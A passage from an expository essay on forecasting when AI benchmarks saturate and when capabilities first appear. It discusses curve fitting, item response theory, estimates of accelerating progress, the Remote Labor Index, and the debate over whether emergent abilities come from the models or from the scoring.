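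The logistic curve fitted best on MMLU, with a ceiling of 94%, and on GPQA Diamond, with a ceiling of 92%. On GPQA Diamond its fit score was 16.7, clearly better than the straight line's 29.6 (lower is better). On MMLU the scores were 25.9 and 27.0, too close to favor either. A straight line fitted best on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. On HumanEval, a programming test, the Gompertz curve fitted best, but its ceiling was 104%, which no model can reach.

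These ceilings are weak guides for a forecaster because Krakauer estimated four parameters for each curve from only seven points for MMLU and eight for GPQA Diamond. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* provides an independent check for GPQA Diamond. It flagged 4% of the questions it examined as probably mislabelled. If models failed all of those and the benchmark had no other flaws, the ceiling would be near 96%. In the worked example, a difference of that size in the ceiling would move the date of a 90% score by several months.

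A much larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such curves stay in place as new models appear. It used thousands of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to estimate the score a developer can reach after later training, given the computing power used for initial training. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers drew an S-curve meant to have 98% of models on or below it. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods, the last ending in March 2025.

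On four of the benchmarks, which test science questions, broad knowledge and reasoning, the share of new models scoring below the old curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest problems in MATH, too many new models scored above the curve, most clearly in the earliest comparison. The same happened to a lesser degree on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions exactly. Developers were getting better mathematics scores from the same computing power, so a curve fitted in one quarter was too low by the next.

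The two-point margin is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a curve drawn much too high, with every model under it, would miss the 98% target by only two points. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalises errors in both directions, and it was stable on the same four benchmarks. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve's average error was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing power.

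Zhang and colleagues' results support using an S-curve, which predicted the scores of the next period's models slightly better than a more flexible curve did. But they predicted scores from computing power, not dates, and tested each curve only within the range of computing power it had already covered. To forecast saturation, a forecaster has to extrapolate beyond the highest score so far and estimate how fast models will move along the curve.

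### How fast models move along the curve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how fast AI capabilities have risen, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with every model scored on at least four. It fits the item formula with difficulty and discrimination to whole benchmarks, and calls the discrimination the slope. The equation has no term for time, but the estimated capabilities of the best models still rose roughly linearly with release date, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly gain is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

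The unit is a convention, because doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty would predict the same scores. The fit fixes it by setting the slope of one benchmark, a common-sense test named WinoGrande, to 1. On other benchmarks, the pace in logits a year is 0.55 times the slope. A benchmark with a slope of 3.6 would climb by two logits a year, as in the worked example. Given the confidence interval for the pace, scores on it would reach 90% between six and nine months after the last reading.

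A common scale helps most when a benchmark has few results of its own, because the pace of progress can be estimated from dozens of other tests. But a benchmark may not follow the general trend. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation explained 71% of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. Much of the remaining variation comes from specialisation, such as the strength of Anthropic's models in programming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore suggests that extrapolating from a benchmark's own scores may work better where such differences are large. It also warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

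If the trend continued to October 2028, capability would reach about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. That increase is about three times the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The projection assumes that whatever has driven progress continues at the same rate. According to the same source, it might not, because growth in computing power could slow or AI systems could begin to speed up AI research.

### How such forecasts have turned out

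A forecaster can test this method by hiding recent results, extending the earlier trend and comparing the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this with a trend that ended at the start of September 2024, and the forecast slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. The date was deliberately chosen to make the test hard, because reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived just afterwards. Every model that set a new record in the test period was a reasoning model.

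Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated the exercise many times. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early results, predicted the results of models released over the next six months, then added one more result and fitted the curves again. It used four measures of capability: its own index (which grew out of the Rosetta Stone method), METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics scale, and WeirdML (a test of unusual machine-learning tasks). A single straight line predicted less accurately than curves that allowed progress to speed up on the first three measures, but it did best on WeirdML.

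Other forecasts have also been too low, including the curves for mathematics in Zhang and colleagues' study. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but recent models have improved about tenfold a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

In these tests, progress matched the earlier trend or ran ahead of it. Where it ran ahead, benchmarks would have saturated sooner than a forecaster expected. The index, the mathematics scale and the time horizons all sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The tests also compare trends in capability or score, not saturation dates published in advance, so they cannot show what share of benchmarks saturated early. They still give a forecaster reason to leave a wider margin for early saturation than sampling error alone would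 suggest.

A forecaster who has no mid-range scores can still use a benchmark's age. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of their 60 benchmarks showed saturation, and that older benchmarks were more likely to show it. Benchmarks curated by experts were less likely to, but age may partly explain this, because benchmarks built in different ways also differed in age. Keeping the test questions secret made little difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. These findings give the odds that a benchmark of a given type is saturated at one moment, which is much less precise than a date calculated from three good scores.

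### When the pace changes

The largest forecasting errors came from changes in the pace of progress, so it matters how often the pace changes and how quickly a forecaster can detect a change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for a single change in the slope of its own trend and found one in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterward, 1.95 times as fast.

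The same method is unreliable for detecting when progress accelerates. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. A forecaster who reacted to every reported acceleration would often shorten forecasts when progress had not sped up.

Epoch AI found that two lines described its three accelerating measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the line for reasoning models, because there were none to fit it to. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so the data do not determine a growth rate. The three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train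 models on the results. Scores on benchmarks in other fields may have kept rising at their old pace.

A second change may have begun in late 2025. Staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished benchmark results, including those of unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

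Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that this gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

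Outsiders can check only part of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The visible data also allow more than one reading. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no other change of pace, though the unreleased models are evidence against this. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fitted well.

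The difference between a jump and a faster pace matters much less for saturation than for events further off. In the worked example, a jump of half a logit brings both the 90% score and an event three years away forward by three months. Doubling the pace brings the 90% score forward by less than four months, but the later event by 18 months. The forecast of saturation is safer because it covers a shorter period. Across METR's range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, the wait for a 90% score would be between two and a half and six and a half months.

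Because the distance is short, the forecaster may also learn of an acceleration too late to revise the forecast. If the pace doubled just after the last reading, the next reading, six months later, would be 95% instead of 88%, and scores would have passed 90% more than two months before that reading.

How long the acceleration lasts depends on its cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with research. If that is right, better models would speed up work on their successors, and a forecaster should expect the line in logits to keep bending upwards. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

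### Whether a straight line on the ability scale means anything

All these forecasts assume that a logit near the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as a logit near the top. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that it need not. Degrees on a thermometer are equal steps of temperature, but nobody has shown that units of AI capability are equal steps of anything. The logistic formula assumes a spacing, in which a rise from 50% to 73% equals a rise from 73% to 88% because both are one logit. The second rise is about a third smaller in percentage points, so equal progress in logits looks like a slowdown in the scores.

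Lewis also points out that the logistic formula is not the only one that fits the data. When Epoch AI's researchers replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was as good, scoring 0.868 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.864 for the logistic. The resulting spacing between models can also differ from people's impressions. On the index, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about half as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people found the earlier one more impressive.

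Part of this objection does not affect forecasts of saturation. We can stretch or squeeze the ability scale without changing any predicted score, as long as we adjust the score curve to match. Whether to call the growth "steady" is therefore a matter of convention. Whether the logits of a benchmark's scores, plotted against time, continue along the line they have followed so far is still a matter of fact, and if they do, the forecast date will be right whatever the units of ability mean.

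The choice of formula matters near the ends of the curve. In the worked example, the straight line reaches 90% about three months earlier than the logistic curve, a difference as large as the margin for sampling error. Later scores can help show which formula fits better. Four and a half months after the last reading, the straight line predicts a score of 90% and the logistic curve 85%, with a standard error of 2.5 points on 200 items. After seven months, the predictions are 100% and 90%. Krakauer's fits suggest that the better formula may differ between benchmarks, so a careful forecaster would give both dates.

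Lewis accepts that a set of items with equal discrimination could provide a scale with real units, namely the odds of answering correctly. He objects that this scale would measure skill at answering the questions, whereas people care about general capability. But a saturation forecast only has to predict how well models answer the questions. The objection is stronger against the claim that progress has doubled in speed, because that claim compares progress on a lower part of the scale with progress on a higher part, and so depends on how the formula spaces scores. It also applies to any forecast of what models will be able to do outside the test.

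Lewis's most specific challenge concerns the acceleration of 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around the same time as reasoning models, and most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where those models are strongest. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. An index that combines old and new tests can separate faster progress from sharper tests only if every benchmark's score curve has the same basic shape, which is doubtful. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose contents did not change in this way, showed no acceleration.

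Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive", since a real acceleration measured with sharper tests would look the same. Epoch AI offers another explanation for the WeirdML results, which is that recent training has not focused on working with only five attempts and no outside tools, as WeirdML requires. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change of pace. Until the question is settled, part of the pace a forecaster takes from a combined index may come from the changing mix of tests. Three mid-range scores on one unchanged benchmark don't have this problem, because no items have been added.

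## Why scores near zero say little about when a capability will appear

Models get mid-range scores on a benchmark only once they can do part of what it tests. Predicting the onset of a capability means using earlier scores, from models that mostly lack it, and these are at or near the benchmark's floor. Scores there can be the same whether models will pass half the items in three years or in ten.

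### Three kinds of floor

Because every test has a limited number of items, its lowest scores are coarse. On a test of 200 items, the smallest score above zero is 0.5%. A model that passes such items once in a thousand tries will score zero 82% of the time, and a model that passes them once in a million tries will almost always score zero. A forecaster who sees only a score of zero can't tell which of these models produced it.

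On multiple-choice benchmarks, guessing raises the floor above zero. With four options per question, a model that knows 1% of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 25.75%, compared with 25% from guessing alone. On a 200-question test, chance typically moves a score by about three percentage points, which hides the difference.

All-or-nothing grading gives no credit for partial progress, so a model can improve greatly while its score stays near zero. Suppose a project has ten parts and a model gets each part right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole project about six times in a million. If its success rate on each part doubles to 60%, it will complete the project about 0.6% of the time. On a test of 200 such projects, the expected number completed rises from almost zero to about one.

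Adding items makes a test less coarse, and asking for written answers removes most of the guessing, but neither gives credit for half-finished work, and all-or-nothing grading can leave out a lot of it. On the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the tasks but scores 77.4% with partial credit. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 both pass 43.4%, but their scores differ by almost three points with partial credit. When pass rates are near zero, partial credit can reveal progress that they miss, as can letting a model try each task many times.

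### What a score of zero rules out

Suppose the best model passes none of 200 written-answer items, all equally difficult and with a discrimination of 1. If its chance of passing each item is P, the chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − P)^200. Setting this to 5% and solving for P gives

P = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

A forecaster can therefore be 95% confident that the pass rate is below 1.5%. Since ln(0.015 / 0.985) is −4.2, the midpoint of the score curve, where the model would pass half the items, is at least 4.2 logits away.

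A score of zero sets no upper limit on how far the model is below the midpoint. The table shows how likely a score of zero is at various distances, and how long the model's successors would need to reach the midpoint if they gained one logit every six months, the pace used in the example of mid-range scores.

| Logits below the midpoint | Pass rate on each item | Chance of no passes in 200 | Time to the midpoint |
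|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1.5% | 5% | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 0.25% | 61% | 3 years |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99% | 5 years |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | almost 100% | 10 years |

The further away the midpoint is, the better it fits a score of zero. A statistical program that estimates ability by maximizing the likelihood of the results will give estimates that fall towards minus infinity, because lowering the ability always makes 200 failures slightly more likely.

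A longer test does not solve this unless the model passes some of the extra items. If it fails all of 2,000 items, the 95% upper limit on its pass rate falls to 0.15%, and the midpoint is at least 6.5 logits away instead of 4.2. The forecaster then knows that the capability is further off than a shorter test could show, but still has no upper limit on how far.

Even the lower limit is firm only in logits. To turn it into a date, the forecaster has to know how many logits models gain per year on these particular items, and can't learn that from a run of zeros. Suppose three successive models, released six months apart, are 10, 8 and 6 logits below the midpoint. At that fast pace, a model will pass half the items 18 months after the third test. The chance that all three models score zero is 56%. If progress had stopped and all three were 10 logits below, the chance would be 97%. Three zeros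 are therefore less than twice as likely under complete stagnation as under rapid progress, so they are very weak evidence for either.

The forecaster with three mid-range scores on the same number of items could tell from the scores how far models had to go and how fast they were improving, and could predict when the score would reach 90% to within three months. A forecaster with three zeros has to take the rate of improvement from other benchmarks and work out the distance from an independent estimate of the items' difficulty. If that rate is three times too slow, a predicted wait of "at least 25 months" should be at least eight.

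### How much an item reveals at each end

Statistical information measures the same problem item by item. It compares how much a small gain in ability changes the pass rate with how much the result varies by chance:

information = (slope of the item's curve)² / (P × (1 − P))

Without guessing, the slope is discrimination × P × (1 − P), and the formula reduces to

information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

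An item with a discrimination of 1 carries 0.25 units of information when the model passes it half the time and 0.0099 when the model passes it 1% or 99% of the time.

Guessing removes this symmetry. In the three-parameter model, which Truong and Koyejo give for multiple-choice tests, let K be the chance that the model knows the answer. The pass rate P is then floor + (1 − floor) × K, which makes the curve flatter by a factor of (1 − floor). Putting the new slope into the first formula gives

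information = discrimination² × (1 − floor) × K² × (1 − K) / P

The next table applies both formulas, with a discrimination of 1 and a floor of 25% for the four-option items. The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, though this approximation is less reliable at the extremes.

| Chance of knowing the answer | Information, written answer | Information, four options | Standard error on 200 written items | Standard error on 200 four-option items |
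|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0003 | 0.7 logits | 4.2 logits |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.14 logits | 0.18 logits |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0074 | 0.7 logits | 0.8 logits |

A four-option multiple-choice item gives a forecaster about 26 times as much information about a model that knows 99% of the answers as about one that knows 1%. This is because a model can guess correctly when it doesn't know the answer. A model that knows 1% of the answers passes 25.75% of the items on average, and 96% of those passes are lucky guesses. When a model knows 99%, almost all its passes come from knowledge, and it fails only items it doesn't know.

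If a model passes 50% of written-answer items, 200 items are enough to estimate its ability as precisely as about 5,000 would at a pass rate of 1%. If the items have four options and the model knows 1% of the answers, the same precision takes about 170,000 items, about twelve times as many as MMLU has.

This asymmetry is real, unlike the supposed one in the S-shape of the score curve, but it depends on the test. Faulty marking similarly makes scores near the ceiling less informative. Suppose a written-answer test has no guessing, but its marking rejects 8% of correct answers at random. The information at the top, where the model knows 99% of the answers, falls from 0.0099 to about 0.0010. At the bottom, where it knows 1%, the information falls only to 0.0091. The top of the curve is then about one-ninth as informative as the bottom, so a forecaster could date the first successes more easily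 than the last ones.

Guessing explains why onset is hard to see on multiple-choice tests, but not why it is also hard to see on tests that require a finished piece of work. Scores near zero on those tests are uninformative because they lie at one end of the curve, and a forecaster of onset has no scores from the middle to use instead.

### The Remote Labor Index at 2.5%

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. The projects included product design, architectural plans, video animation and data analysis, and took the professionals 28.9 hours on average. A project counted as automated only if at least two of three human evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

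In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. Mazeika and colleagues say they scored 230 private projects, but all their published rates match whole numbers of projects out of 240. The other agents automated between two and five projects. Even the difference between six and two is not statistically significant at the conventional 95% level, so the first results gave almost no indication of how fast agents were improving.

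The grading was all-or-nothing. About 18% of the agents' submissions had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. Others came much closer but still counted as failures, such as web games that worked but had graphics below professional standard. Mazeika and colleagues also asked evaluators which of two agents' submissions was closer to acceptable, and found steady improvement that the pass rates didn't show.

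Agents cannot produce an acceptable floor plan by guessing, but evaluators' mistakes can raise scores just as lucky guesses would. If evaluators wrongly accepted 1% of failed projects, they would add two passes to a true total of four. The researchers therefore rechecked every accepted submission. This protects against false passes, but the score would still omit any good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

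The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence interval for these rates. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar freelance work, the exact 95% interval around six passes runs from 0.9% to 5.4%. Those few percentage points span 1.8 logits on the ability scale, from 4.7 to 2.9 logits below the midpoint. If ability rises by two logits a year, uncertainty about the starting point alone would spread the date of a 50% score over about 11 months.

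The pace of progress was even less certain. The table shows the score a forecaster would have predicted for October 2026, depending on that pace and the true pass rate in October 2025.

| Pace | Starting from 0.9% | Starting from 2.5% | Starting from 5.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logit a year | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| Two logits a year | 6% | 16% | 30% |
| Four logits a year | 34% | 58% | 76% |

Given the first score, a later score could have been anywhere from no visible change to three-quarters of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the model of that name had reached 41.3%, or 99 projects, a gain of 3.3 logits in just over a year.

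Mazeika and colleagues wrote that most economically valuable remote work was "far beyond" the agents' capabilities. That was a fair description of the submissions, since evaluators rejected at least 234 of each agent's 240. But the low scores were not evidence that agents would take many years to become capable of the work.

### What forecasters made of the low scores

People who forecast the index seem to have recognised how little they knew. In early February 2026, when the best published score was still below 5%, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, a question on a play-money prediction market, had these odds for the end of the year:

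| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6% |
| 10% to 20% | 20% |
| 20% to 30% | 24% |
| 30% to 40% | 18% |
| 40% to 50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The middle 80% of this forecast runs from about 12% to nearly 70%. Anthropic's figure is well within that span, in a range that traders considered less likely than the 10% to 20% range. Only results that the benchmark's makers publish count toward the question, so Anthropic's figure does not settle it.

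The market copied its question from an annual forecasting survey. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's organisers wrote that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks overall. Forecasts for individual benchmarks still missed in both directions. Progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was faster than the median forecast, while Jonas Vollmer, who placed 10th of 413 forecasters, had expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified.

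Other forecasters took low scores as a sign of slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best score to rise from 14% in 2026 to 33% by the end of 2030, a gain of 1.1 logits in about four years. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose three times as much in one year. After newer results came in, the institute judged that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

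Forecasting the Remote Labor Index became easier once scores were no longer near zero. About eight months after the first results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 had automated 15.8% of the projects, or 38. A straight line in logits through that score and the original 2.5% predicts 34% four months after that, with a 95% interval from 21% to 50%. The actual score was 41.3%. Most of that interval's width comes from extending the line past the second score, which magnifies the chance variation in both scores.

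The same calculation would have been useless before the results for Fable 5 and two other new models, when the best score was 4.17%, or ten projects. That was a gain of 0.5 logits over the original six projects, with an equally large standard error, so the two scores were compatible with anything from no progress to a gain of 1.5 logits.

Part of the rise to 15.8% came from changes in testing. The original setup had a limit of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs. The Center for AI Safety raised this to $50 for the newer models and to $150 for Fable 5. The center also gave agents more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent to criticise the work before submission. It found that the critic improved results but published no comparison separating the effect of the setup from that of the models. The rise of 3.3 logits therefore reflects both progress in models and changes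 in testing, and a forecaster in 2025 would have had to predict both.

The Center for AI Safety also found that a grading method calibrated on scores near zero can fail when scores rise. It built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted the judge's strictness until its acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3% on four earlier models, or about 32 accepted projects in all. But the judge was far too lenient on newer models, accepting 17.9% of the work from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where humans accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of the work from Anthropic's Opus 4.8, where humans accepted 8.33%. A forecaster who relied on the judge would have seen a much sharper rise than the one that occurred. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores didn't show how close any of them was to professional quality.

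On the Remote Labor Index, the time an unsolved project would take a person gave little indication of how much better a model would have to be to complete it. Longer tasks are harder for models on many software tests, and the time horizon is based on this pattern. But when the Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern on the Remote Labor Index, it found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

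## Whether sudden onset lies in the model or in the scoring

Models can improve for years while their scores stay at zero, so a sudden rise in scores does not prove that the models changed suddenly. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how many of the recorded jumps come from the models and how many from the scoring. This matters to forecasters because if only the scoring makes an onset look sudden, a finer measure would show the capability improving before the jump.

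### The dispute over emergent abilities

The abrupt jumps that Ganguli and colleagues described in 2022 got their usual name the same year, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

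In their examples, the point of onset varied between models. GPT-3 began to do three-digit arithmetic after about 2 × 10^22 training operations, but Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23, five times as many. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's training compute and no major change in design.

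Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection to their claim, that marking only exact answers as correct can hide gradual gains. They checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Even among models too small to score above chance, larger ones gave the correct answers more probability. But jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer cannot be partly correct, and the smooth gain in probability did not show at what model size the score would start to rise.

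The following year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed sudden onset mainly to the scoring. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens (here, digits or short groups of digits) must change to correct the answer, and the abrupt rise became gradual. Adding test questions had a similar effect even with exact-answer marking, because the larger test showed that the small models were already above chance. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by changing the scoring.

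In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, since updated), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 instead of 9724 for 4237 + 5487, only one digit is wrong but the answer is off by 7,000. They also criticise Schaeffer and colleagues' search for emergence in BIG-Bench, which required the gap between the best and worst scores to be over 100 times the median difference between successive scores. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would reach a ratio of only 8.5. A threshold this strict would miss many jumps that matter to a forecaster. The complaint about edit distance is less damaging, since a measure can reveal gradual change in a model even if it is a poor guide to how useful the answers are.

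### How a ten-step task produces a jump

All-or-nothing scoring lowers scores most on tasks with many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds independently with chance p, the chance of completing the task is p^10. Assuming each step follows the simplest item response formula, the table also shows how far the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of a single step.

| Reliability of each step | Ability above the step's difficulty | Chance of completing all ten |
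|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.5 logits | 1% |
| 80% | 1.4 logits | 11% |
| 90% | 2.2 logits | 35% |
| 95% | 2.9 logits | 60% |
| 99% | 4.6 logits | 90% |
| 99.9% | 6.9 logits | 99% |

When the reliability of each step in a ten-step task rises from 80% to 95%, the completion rate rises from 11% to 60%. Scoring only finished tasks therefore shows a gain of 49 percentage points, although the reliability of each step rose by only 15.

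On this curve, ability has to rise by 0.8 logits to take the ten-step task's completion rate from 1% to 10%, but by about 2.4 logits to take it from 90% to 99%. For a single item, each of those increases takes 2.4 logits. If ability grows by one logit a year, the ten-step task goes from 1% to 10% in ten months, while a single item takes 29. Multi-step scoring therefore gives forecasters less time between the first successes and a substantial score.

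A forecaster who knew how reliable each step was could still calculate the date. The average reliability is not enough, because one unreliable step can make the whole task fail. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 10%, the average is 90%, which would suggest a completion rate of 35%, but the true rate is 9%. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes; if it did, the rate would be higher.

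### Why multiple-choice scores are erratic

A multiple-choice question may need only one short answer, yet scores on such questions are also hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the scoring procedure:

1. The model gives each option a probability, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of the right option's probability rises fairly steadily with training compute.
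2. The scoring program ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. The program takes the option with the largest share as the model's answer and marks it right or wrong.

The second step makes the result depend on how probability is divided among the wrong options. A model that gives the right option 40% passes if three wrong options have 20% each, but fails if a single wrong option has 60%. The invented example below has four models of increasing size, and the two remaining options always have 1% each.

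| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Right option's share after rescaling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 4% | 3% | 44% | Pass |
| Second | 8% | 10% | 40% | Fail |
| Third | 16% | 12% | 53% | Pass |
| Largest | 32% | 40% | 43% | Fail |

The right option's probability doubles from each model to the next, but the results alternate between correct and incorrect. A forecaster would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options, which can vary by several orders of magnitude even when the right option's probability is the same.

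Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much the choice of scoring method weakens the correlation between score and training compute, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. They calculated the correlation separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a science test, it was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when the score was the logarithm of the right option's probability. After rescaling, it was above 0.75 for only 40%, and pass-or-fail marking reduced the correlations further. The Brier score, which takes account of how confident a model is, did not restore them. Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either, because shifts in probability among the wrong options need not cancel out.

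The way a model divides probability among the wrong options affects onset more than saturation. On a question with four options, the right one always has the highest probability if its share is above 50% and never does if its share is below 25%, so the division among the wrong options matters only between those values. A model that can't distinguish the options and divides its probability evenly is at 25%, the bottom of that range. Once the right option's share is above 50%, shifts among the wrong options can't make the model fail.

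### Jumps that finer scoring does not remove

Later work found jumps that persisted under smoother measures. In a 2024 study described by Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and found jumps on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, even when they scored the models by the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options, so this result does not fully separate the model from the scoring. Gu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence because they found sharp transitions in the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. When they mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text, models below a certain size memorised almost none of the facts, even after thousands of repetitions.

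Some tasks also require a minimum number of layers, the successive stages of processing inside a model. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model with too few layers cannot solve, however generously its answers are marked. This proves that real jumps in ability are possible, but the problem is artificial, so it doesn't show how common they are.

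Chance in training could reconcile the two sides. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on tasks such as counting, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. Near the point of onset, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, but the share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A similar split appeared in 80 retrained copies of two larger models, including under a continuous measure.

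Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they see one draw from that distribution. Suppose the chance of learning a task is 10%, 50% and 90% at three successive sizes, and a developer trains one model at each. The first success comes at the smallest size 10% of the time, at the middle size 45% of the time and at the largest 41% of the time. All three models fail in the remaining 4% or so. Even a forecaster who knew the three chances could not say which size would produce the first success.

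*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to a cause inside the model. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words. On tasks such as copying a string of text, the ability appeared when a model learned a particular attention pattern, and when this happened in training varied with the random seed. Putting the pattern into an earlier version of the same model made the ability appear sooner. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more often.

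Researchers who know the mechanism behind a capability can watch for its parts to form. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* did this with 30 small language models with identical settings. One attention component, which looks back at the previous word, forms before the models learn to continue repeated sequences. Its formation time predicted the order in which the models gained this ability almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median warning of about 15% of the training run. But in an artificial language that rewarded the component for another reason, the component gave a false alarm in all ten models that the researchers had prevented from gaining the ability. Adding a second condition, based on the rest of the mechanism, removed the false alarms. For most capabilities that worry forecasters, nobody has described the mechanism in comparable detail.

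### Repeating a task until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for successes too rare for an ordinary test to catch. Their method, PassUntil, runs a model on an item until the model succeeds once or twice or reaches a limit of about 100,000 tries. Two successes in 40,000 tries give an estimated pass rate of 0.005%.

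They expected the pass rate P to follow

P = exp(−c × size^(−a))

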